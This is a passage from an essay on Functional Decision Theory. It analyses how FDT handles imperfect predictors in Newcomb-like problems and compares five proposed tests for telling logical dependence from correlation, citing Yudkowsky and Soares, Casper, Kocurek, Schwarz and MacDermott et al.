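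The broad reading has a different problem with versions of S that weigh the agent's considerations slightly differently than she does. Their Δ depends on how she imagines choosing otherwise, so FDT may not determine where the switch happens. This gap is more serious than a sharp switch, because an agent who has to choose can't leave the matter vague. She could assign probabilities to the different ways of imagining her choice and average the results, which would make her Δ rise smoothly again, but FDT doesn't specify those probabilities.

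### A gene reader and a simulator with the same errors

Bentham's Bulldog compares a physical cause directly with a predictor by imagining a gene reader and a simulator whose forecasts always agree. The gene matches people's choices in 99.9% of cases, and the simulation is wrong only about the people whose choices don't match their genes. The opaque box holds $3,000 if it is full, and the other box holds $1,000.

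Bentham's Bulldog objects that FDT gives different advice about the two. This would break a principle the essay calls *Equivalent predictions*: if two methods always give the same predictions, it shouldn't matter to the player which one the predictor used.

As several commenters replied, FDT recommends two-boxing against both predictors. The simulator's errors follow the gene, so whatever she decides, a player with the gene finds the box empty and a player without it finds the box full. Δ is therefore 0. If the errors were random, Δ would be 0.998, one-boxing would be worth $2,997 and two-boxing $1,003, and the objection would be right about what FDT recommends.

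One of these commenters said that the player can break the simulator by deciding against her gene. Another said that FDT gives the same answer in both cases because it respects the principle that Bentham's Bulldog accuses it of breaking. Two methods that would agree whatever her function returned do have the same P₁ and P₂, and so the same Δ. FDT can treat two methods differently only if they have agreed about everyone so far but would disagree for some output of her function.

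Bentham's Bulldog defends the principle with a thought experiment in which both predictors send a signal, and whichever signal arrives first determines what goes in the box. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the player needn't care which arrives first, since both signals have the same content.

Suppose the simulation works, so it would follow a player who went against her gene. A player without the gene is thinking of taking both boxes. If she does, she will get $4,000 if the gene reader's signal wins the race, and almost certainly $1,000 if the simulator's signal wins. The race matters to her because the signals would disagree if she took both boxes, even if she ends up taking one and they agree. Anyone who says the race can't matter is assuming that the signals would agree whatever she did, and in that case FDT gives the same advice about the gene reader and the simulator.

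The race falls between a physical cause and a predictor. If the simulator's signal arrives first with probability q, Δ is 0.998q. With these payoffs, one-boxing is better when q exceeds about 33.4%.

The case still appears in the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay, but no longer in the versions on Bentham's Bulldog's own site and LessWrong, though readers discuss it in the comments on both. One commenter quotes a wording in which the sure box also holds $3,000. With those payoffs, nobody would have a reason to leave the sure box, even against a perfect simulator. The summary on the author's site still lists as a problem for FDT that it matters which of two perfectly correlated processes the predictor used. Without the example, that line doesn't specify whether the correlation would hold whatever the player decided, and the objection depends on the answer.

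### A series in which the advice changes twice

Pragmatic FDT accepts that the advice jumps, and its author thinks MacAskill understated how often. The author goes through a series of four situations, in which the advice changes from two boxes to one and back again:

| Situation | Pragmatic FDT's advice | Usual result for an agent who follows it |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor goes by nationality | Two boxes | $1,001,000 for a Scot, $1,000 for an English player |
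| The predictor is a shrewd human | Usually two boxes | $1,000 |
| The predictor runs a full simulation | One box | $1,000,000 |
| The agent can tell whether she is in the simulation | One box if simulated, two if real | $1,001,000 |

The author extends the nationality case by asking why Scots one-box. Perhaps they follow something like FDT, and the predictor has noticed which theory they follow without working out what it recommends here. A Scot who one-boxes for that reason overestimates the predictor's insight. As Scots realise this, they start taking both boxes and find the opaque one full. This should last only until the predictor updates his figures. The English might try putting on a Scottish accent, but this works only if the predictor goes by accent, in which case he is no longer predicting from nationality.

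The switch to one-boxing could come earlier than the author places it, because the Δ rule may already recommend one-boxing against the shrewd human.

The switch back to two-boxing has a different source. The predictor is the same in the last two situations, and only the agent has improved. Her function now receives different inputs in the simulation and in reality, which breaks the dependence. This change can also be gradual. Suppose she has a hunch about whether she is real, and the hunch is right with probability d, independently in the simulation and in reality. If she one-boxes when she seems to be simulated and two-boxes when she seems to be real, the box is full with probability d, and she collects the extra $1,000 with probability d. Her plan is worth

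d × $1,000,000 + d × $1,000 = d × $1,001,000.

Always one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, so the plan is better only if d is above about 99.9%. An agent whose hunches are right 99% of the time would get $9,010 less on average by trusting them than by always one-boxing.

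## Proposed tests for telling dependence from correlation

In every case so far, FDT's advice has depended on whether the forecast would have been different if the agent's decision function had returned a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares require only that an agent who imagines a different output also imagines changes in "all and only those things" that depend on it, but they don't specify how. A test for dependence can therefore fail by missing a forecast that would have changed or by counting one that would have stayed the same. Defenders and critics of FDT have discussed five tests.

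### Computing the same function

On the strict test, which follows a strict reading of Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, a forecast depends on the agent's function only if the predictor, or something the predictor relies on, computes that function. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* applies the definition generously, claiming that if you predict a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, you and the calculator both depend on the addition function. That is true if you add the numbers. But if the screen is broken and always shows 76, someone who has noticed this will make the same prediction without adding anything, so a correct prediction is not enough to pass the test.

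MacAskill's objection that most predictors compute nothing like the agent's function is weaker than it looks, because the computing can happen earlier in the chain that leads to the prediction. In the example of the 100 earlier games, the agent's past selves did the computing. The LessWrong user who gave that example doubts that a decision procedure could have effects in two places unless something computed at least part of it in both. Even Death's appointment book fits this pattern in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where its entries come from an accurate prediction of the agent's decision procedure.

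*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* also raises a harder objection, that nothing settles which function a physical process computes. Most accounts of physical computation match the states of a process to the steps of a calculation, and many such matchings are usually possible. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the steps of the agent's reasoning. On the strict test, she would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined choosing differently, and the effect on her income could outweigh anything in the boxes. Translating between two calculators that use the minus sign differently doesn't answer this objection, because the translation shows that different-looking processes can match, and the problem is that too many processes match.

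### Changing the agent's source code

Stephen Casper proposes checking whether the choice of the agent's source code could confound the correlation behind a prediction. Suppose most brown-eyed people take one box and most blue-eyed people take both. A designer who picks an agent's program before the agent enters the world can give a blue-eyed agent a one-boxing program, and a predictor who relies on eye colour will be wrong about her. The designer can't do this to a predictor who infers from the agent's behaviour what sort of program she runs, because a different program would have behaved differently.

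We could test this by randomly assigning a one-boxing program to 100 agents and a two-boxing program to another 100 before the predictor examines any of them. If the predictor then fills the box for 90 of the one-boxers and 15 of the two-boxers, Δ is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Because the assignment is random, eye colour and all other differences between the agents average out. The experiment involves only ordinary causation, and Casper regards FDT as CDT applied to the choice of a program.

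Yudkowsky disagrees with this wording because, in his view, an agent's algorithm stays fixed while she deliberates, and she chooses its output. He imagines a being called Alpha, who rewards only agents whose program picks the alphabetically first option because it comes first. A designer who expects Alpha should install the alphabetical program, so Alpha's reward passes Casper's test. But an agent who already runs FDT can't earn the reward by returning the same option for other reasons, so the reward doesn't depend on her output. Yudkowsky considers the alphabetical program irrational, though useful against Alpha.

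The test also does not specify when the designer acts. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent learns that she will get $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago implied that she would now raise her hand, and $1,000 if she keeps it still. An FDT agent raises it, because what that past state implied depends on what her algorithm returns now. Casper's test gives the same answer only if we imagine the designer acting more than a minute ago.

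One of Casper's readers asked how an agent could choose her program unless an earlier program made that choice, which would start an infinite regress. Another replied that she determines how her program behaves, not which program it is. That reply suggests revising the test to compare two programs that return different choices in this problem but are otherwise as alike as possible. Neither would be alphabetical, so Alpha would reward neither, and the test would give Yudkowsky's answer.

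"As alike as possible" can mean several things. A program might return two-boxing because it puts more weight on a sure $1,000, or because somebody wrote in an exception for this one problem. A predictor who analyses the agent's general reasoning might notice the first change and miss the second. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* finds the same ambiguity in the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. It could mean that addition works differently for just those two numbers, that the plus sign stands for another operation, or that "1048" names a different number. Schwarz asks whether an agent who imagines a different output for one problem may hold fixed her outputs for all the others. If she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

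A defender of CDT can accept the results of the experiment and still take both boxes. *Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?* (2010) considers Tamara, a two-boxer whose predictor would have made the same forecast even if she had taken one box this time. She would have won far more if she had been disposed to one-box, but slightly less if she had only changed this one choice. Casper's experiment changes the disposition, so it shows which program a designer should install. The argument for FDT needs the further premise that the agent should now choose as the designer would have wanted.

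### Learning what the function returns

For the conditional test, the agent supposes that she has just learned that her function returns one-boxing, and asks how likely the opaque box is to be full. Then she does the same for two-boxing. P₁ and P₂ become ordinary conditional probabilities:

Δ = P(full | function returns one-boxing) − P(full | function returns two-boxing).

Yudkowsky and Soares mention such a version of FDT in a footnote but don't adopt it, because they have no definition of a probability conditional on a false mathematical statement. An agent who is still unsure what her function returns can at least begin the calculation.

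Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT, which evaluates a whole way of deciding without first considering what the agent has observed. In the gene problem, an agent who learned that her function returns one-boxing would be 99% sure that she lacks the gene. Δ is then 0.98 and she takes one box, although her DNA would have been the same whatever she chose. The same calculation leads her not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, where FDT was supposed to improve on EDT.

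The test could be repaired by counting only what her output suggests about the outputs of other algorithms, which would include a forecast but exclude a diseased lung. Bentham's Bulldog gives a counterexample, the algorithm that harms people who have a lesion. If the agent learned that her function returns "refrain", she would think it less likely that the algorithm had found a lesion in her, so the repaired test still implies that she shouldn't smoke. The repair also fails in the gene case, because Omega's DNA check is an algorithm too. It fails in both cases because it depends only on what kind of things are correlated, when what matters is why they are correlated.

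MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion. That may be right for practical purposes, but Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion to argue against EDT, and they could not do so if the problem were dismissed. The gene problem also seems well-defined as long as the gene can influence people's reasoning without their noticing.

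Alternatively, the agent can suppose that her function returns one-boxing without treating this as evidence. If you learn that a barometer has fallen, you expect rain, but you don't if you suppose that somebody pushed the needle down. Kocurek, who favours CDT, develops this version in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent's algorithm neither causes nor explains the lesion, so the supposition leaves the lesion unchanged and she smokes.

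Kocurek also argues that the supposition need not be impossible. "My decision algorithm" can work like "the winner of the election", which picks out different people depending on how the election goes. An agent who doesn't know which algorithm she runs can coherently suppose that she runs one that returns one-boxing. The supposition becomes impossible only for an agent who is certain which function she runs and certain that she would run it whatever it returned. Few people are in that position, though an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be.

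Schwarz doubts that that agent's probabilities would still obey the usual rules, since she would have to give full probability to both some statement and its negation. Kocurek replies that they can, as long as we distinguish what she means by "not" from what we mean by it when we state the rules. To find out what else would change, Kocurek suggests that she look for other interpretations of her terms that would make the supposition true, and check what else is true under them. Kocurek presents this as a general method but not a complete theory, since a vast number of interpretations are possible and people consider only a few reasonable ones. The agent would still have to know which interpretations are reasonable to learn whether a forecast changes.

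*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tentatively suggests using the contradictions to find the function's actual output. If supposing an output lets us prove that 0 = 1, we discard that output, and the one that survives is what the function returns. The post says this probably won't work. Even if it did, it would not compare the options. If the function always returns two-boxing, then two-boxing would survive, however much more one-boxing would have paid.

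### Finding a usable mapping

Pragmatic FDT gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. The agent looks for a mapping φ that relabels the inputs and outputs of her own function f as those of some other process g, so that

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that the mapping covers. It need not cover everything. All the ways of taking two boxes can share one label, and two calculators can match even though one of them has an extra key. She acts on a mapping only if she can build it, check it and gain from it. To see what she would gain, she compares her best policy with the policy of a CDT agent, assuming in both cases that the mapping holds, and she weights the difference by the probability that it does. If she finds nothing, she follows CDT.

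The comparison matters in rock-paper-scissors against a program that looks for patterns. A CDT agent may expect to win as often as she loses, but if the program's forecasts match her moves, she will do worse and might be better off not playing.

The test rules out dependence between the US economy and anyone's brain, because nobody has found a mapping between them that a person could use. It also yields the usual conclusion that the gene is only correlated with the decision. To validate a mapping from decisions to genes, the agent would have to see the gene change with her decision.

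This last requirement is harder to apply than it sounds. If we relabel "has the gene" as "takes both boxes", the DNA test agrees with nearly everyone's choice. We never see the same person decide both ways in the same situation, so it is unclear what would show that this agreement isn't a real match. We could vary the problem by lowering the prize to $500, so that the agent will take both boxes. A simulator's forecast will change accordingly, and a gene reader's won't. But a predictor who counts the agent's choices in 100 earlier games would also keep the old forecast, even though that forecast depends on her decision function. To reveal this dependence, we would have to lower the prize in the earlier games as well, and we would know to do so only if we already suspected that her decision function had produced the record.

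Pragmatic FDT raises a related worry, that it may be relying on human judgement where a formal theory should give the answer. It replies that judgement only detects facts about the world, which a good enough algorithm could also detect. It accepts that agents with different abilities will find different mappings and so make different choices. This makes sense as advice to an agent with limited abilities. It is incomplete as an account of dependence, because an agent who takes both boxes against a simulator she failed to recognise has missed a dependence that existed.

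### Graphs with a node for the decision rule

In the ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem, a node for the agent's "predisposition" has to explain why her choice matches the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised* graphs instead, in which every variable has a second node for the mechanism that determines how it responds to its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. On this test, a forecast depends on her if a path of arrows leads from her decision rule to the forecast. With U for utility, the three theories then differ in what they do to the graph:

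- EDT conditions on the act: E(U | act, observations).
- CDT sets the act by hand: E(U | do(act), observations).
- FDT sets the rule by hand: E(U | do(rule)).

Setting the rule can mean changing it on one machine or everywhere it runs. Suppose the agent and her twin run the same source code on separate machines. If we change how the code works on her machine alone, her twin carries on as before, and she should defect. She should cooperate if the change applies wherever the code runs, because her twin then changes too. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph that represents this second kind of change logical-causal, and FDT uses this kind of graph.

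In Newcomb's problem, both kinds of graph contain an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the prediction, because she already had the rule when the predictor examined her. An updateless CDT agent, who sets her own rule by ordinary physical intervention, therefore also takes one box. To find such arrows, MacDermott and colleagues suggest randomly assigning people decision rules and recording what happens, which is essentially Casper's experiment.

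The experiment doesn't reveal the arrow between the twins, since changing the rule on one machine leaves the other as it was. We could change both machines at once, but only if we already knew they were linked. MacDermott and colleagues concede that FDT has "an epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover logical arrows. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a criterion for arrows from a mechanism to a decision rule in mechanised graphs. Such an arrow exists exactly when the best choice of rule depends on that mechanism. This criterion identifies what an agent should respond to, but an FDT agent choosing between the boxes has to know which forecasts respond to her.

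### Where the tests disagree

To compare the tests, suppose that the analyst traces the agent's reasoning without copying it, and that the face-reader responds to what she expects herself to do. Suppose also that her present function produced her past choices, but she has forgotten them. She knows her nationality but has not had her DNA tested. Each entry shows whether the forecast depends on her function according to that test.

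| Predictor | Strict test | Casper's test | Conditional test | Pragmatic FDT | Decision-rule graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can check the match | Yes |
| Past choices | Yes, through her earlier selves | Yes, if the code is older than the record | Yes | Yes, if she finds the link | Yes, if the rule is older than the record |
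| Face-reader | Yes, through her own foresight | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Nationality | No | No | Only if she ignores what she knows | No | No |
| Gene | No | No, unless the gene is part of her code | Yes | No | No |

The analyst passes the strict test if computing a function means reaching its output by any valid method, but fails if it means going through the same steps as the agent.

For past choices, the results of Casper's test and the graph depend on when the new program is installed. A program installed after the hundredth game can't alter the record, so Δ is 0, while one installed before the first game would have produced a different record. An agent who has always decided in the same way should imagine the change happening before the first game. If she switched procedures after game 60, she should imagine it happening then. The strict test gives the same results without mentioning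 dates, because it depends on which computations produced the record.

Pragmatic FDT is cautious about the face-reader because the agent may be unable to use the connection, whereas the other tests check only whether his forecast follows her decision.

In the nationality case, the result of the conditional test depends on what the agent sets aside. If she uses her knowledge that she is English, she is certain that the box is empty and takes both boxes. An updateless agent ignores her observations. If those include her nationality, a function that returns one-boxing is evidence that she is Scottish, so she takes one box and gets nothing. This seems worse than the result Bentham's Bulldog draws from the gene case, because she knows that the box is empty and the predictor never considered how she reasons.

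The answer in the gene case depends on what counts as a person's source code. If it includes the DNA that shaped her brain, a designer who rewrote the code might also remove the gene, which would change Omega's forecast. If the designer may alter only the finished brain, the forecast stays the same. FDT's usual verdict requires the second reading, but Casper's definition doesn't specify which reading applies.

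The tests disagree more sharply about a case not in the table, in which the predictor copies the choice of the agent's old professor. Under the strict test, the forecast depends on her function, because the professor computed that function when he followed the argument he later taught her. Casper's test shows no dependence, because a designer who gave her a different program wouldn't change what the professor chose years ago. A graph of physical causes shows none either. Experiments on one agent can't detect dependence that comes from someone else computing the same function independently, which is the kind that most distinguishes FDT from CDT.

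### Whether the gap is worse than CDT's

Abram Demski defended FDT by arguing that CDT also takes its causal structure as given. The two theories' formulas do have the same form, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that their own formula for FDT rests on "shakier philosophical foundations", because they have nothing like Pearl's method for discovering causal structure.

MacAskill thinks that without an account of dependence, FDT implies nothing definite even in the examples that motivate it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares accept that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms, but say the classic problems can be handled without one. They seem to be right when the predictor runs an exact simulation, since all five tests agree in that case. MacAskill's complaint is fair when the predictor's model weighs the agent's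 considerations slightly differently than she does. FDT's defenders have not agreed on an answer for such cases, and *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog that supports FDT's recommendations, leaves the question to others.

Schwarz says CDT and FDT differ in what an agent has to suppose. An agent using CDT supposes that an event happens at a particular time, such as reaching for one box. An agent using FDT supposes that a function returns a different output wherever and whenever it is computed. Philosophers understand the first kind of supposition fairly well, but Schwarz says they have no good models of the second, even when what the agent supposes is possible.

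CDT's own suppositions are not entirely settled, however. Schwarz is generally happy with the theory but admits in *Why would you do that?* to worrying about how exactly to spell it out. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that some supposed problems for CDT are really problems for our theories of subjunctive supposition. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* answers Adam Elga's dilemma for CDT in a deterministic world, where an agent who supposes that she acts differently must also suppose a different past or different laws of nature. But these disputes don't affect everyday decisions. Everybody agrees about what would happen if you pressed a light switch, and you can press it and see. FDT's difficulty, by contrast, arises with any imperfect predictor.

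Demski questions whether causal structure is easier to learn. If a robot repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, the simulation matches every move it tries. The robot could easily conclude that it controls the other player, and it would need more information to work out that the two run on separate computers and don't affect each other. Existing methods for finding causes might therefore draw logical arrows without anyone intending it, though Demski adds that such an accident would be a poor foundation.

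The robot's experiments would also distinguish a simulator from a gene reader, because a gene doesn't change when the robot tries something new. But Drescher's weak predictor can't foresee the experiments, so the robot would wrongly conclude that this predictor's forecast doesn't depend on how the robot reasons.

A precise theory can also give bad advice. Yudkowsky and Soares return to the case in which Death knows whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin that would give her a 50% chance of escaping him. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she acts as if she already had at least a 50% chance of escaping and turns the coin down. Yudkowsky and Soares call this wildly irrational. Schwarz replies that most defenders of CDT would not accept that it goes wrong in such cases.

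In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a researcher who works with Pearl's methods suggests that FDT may be less a rival theory than a way of describing problems with strong predictors so that the standard methods give the right answer. *Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?* reaches a similar view starting from CDT. If the forecast might have been different had the agent chosen differently, her choice helps to explain the forecast, and a causal decision theorist should be willing to take that into account and choose one box. Anyone who accepts this needs to know which forecasts would have been different, just as an FDT agent does. A more traditional CDT agent can avoid the question by holding every past forecast fixed, but she will usually find the opaque box empty.
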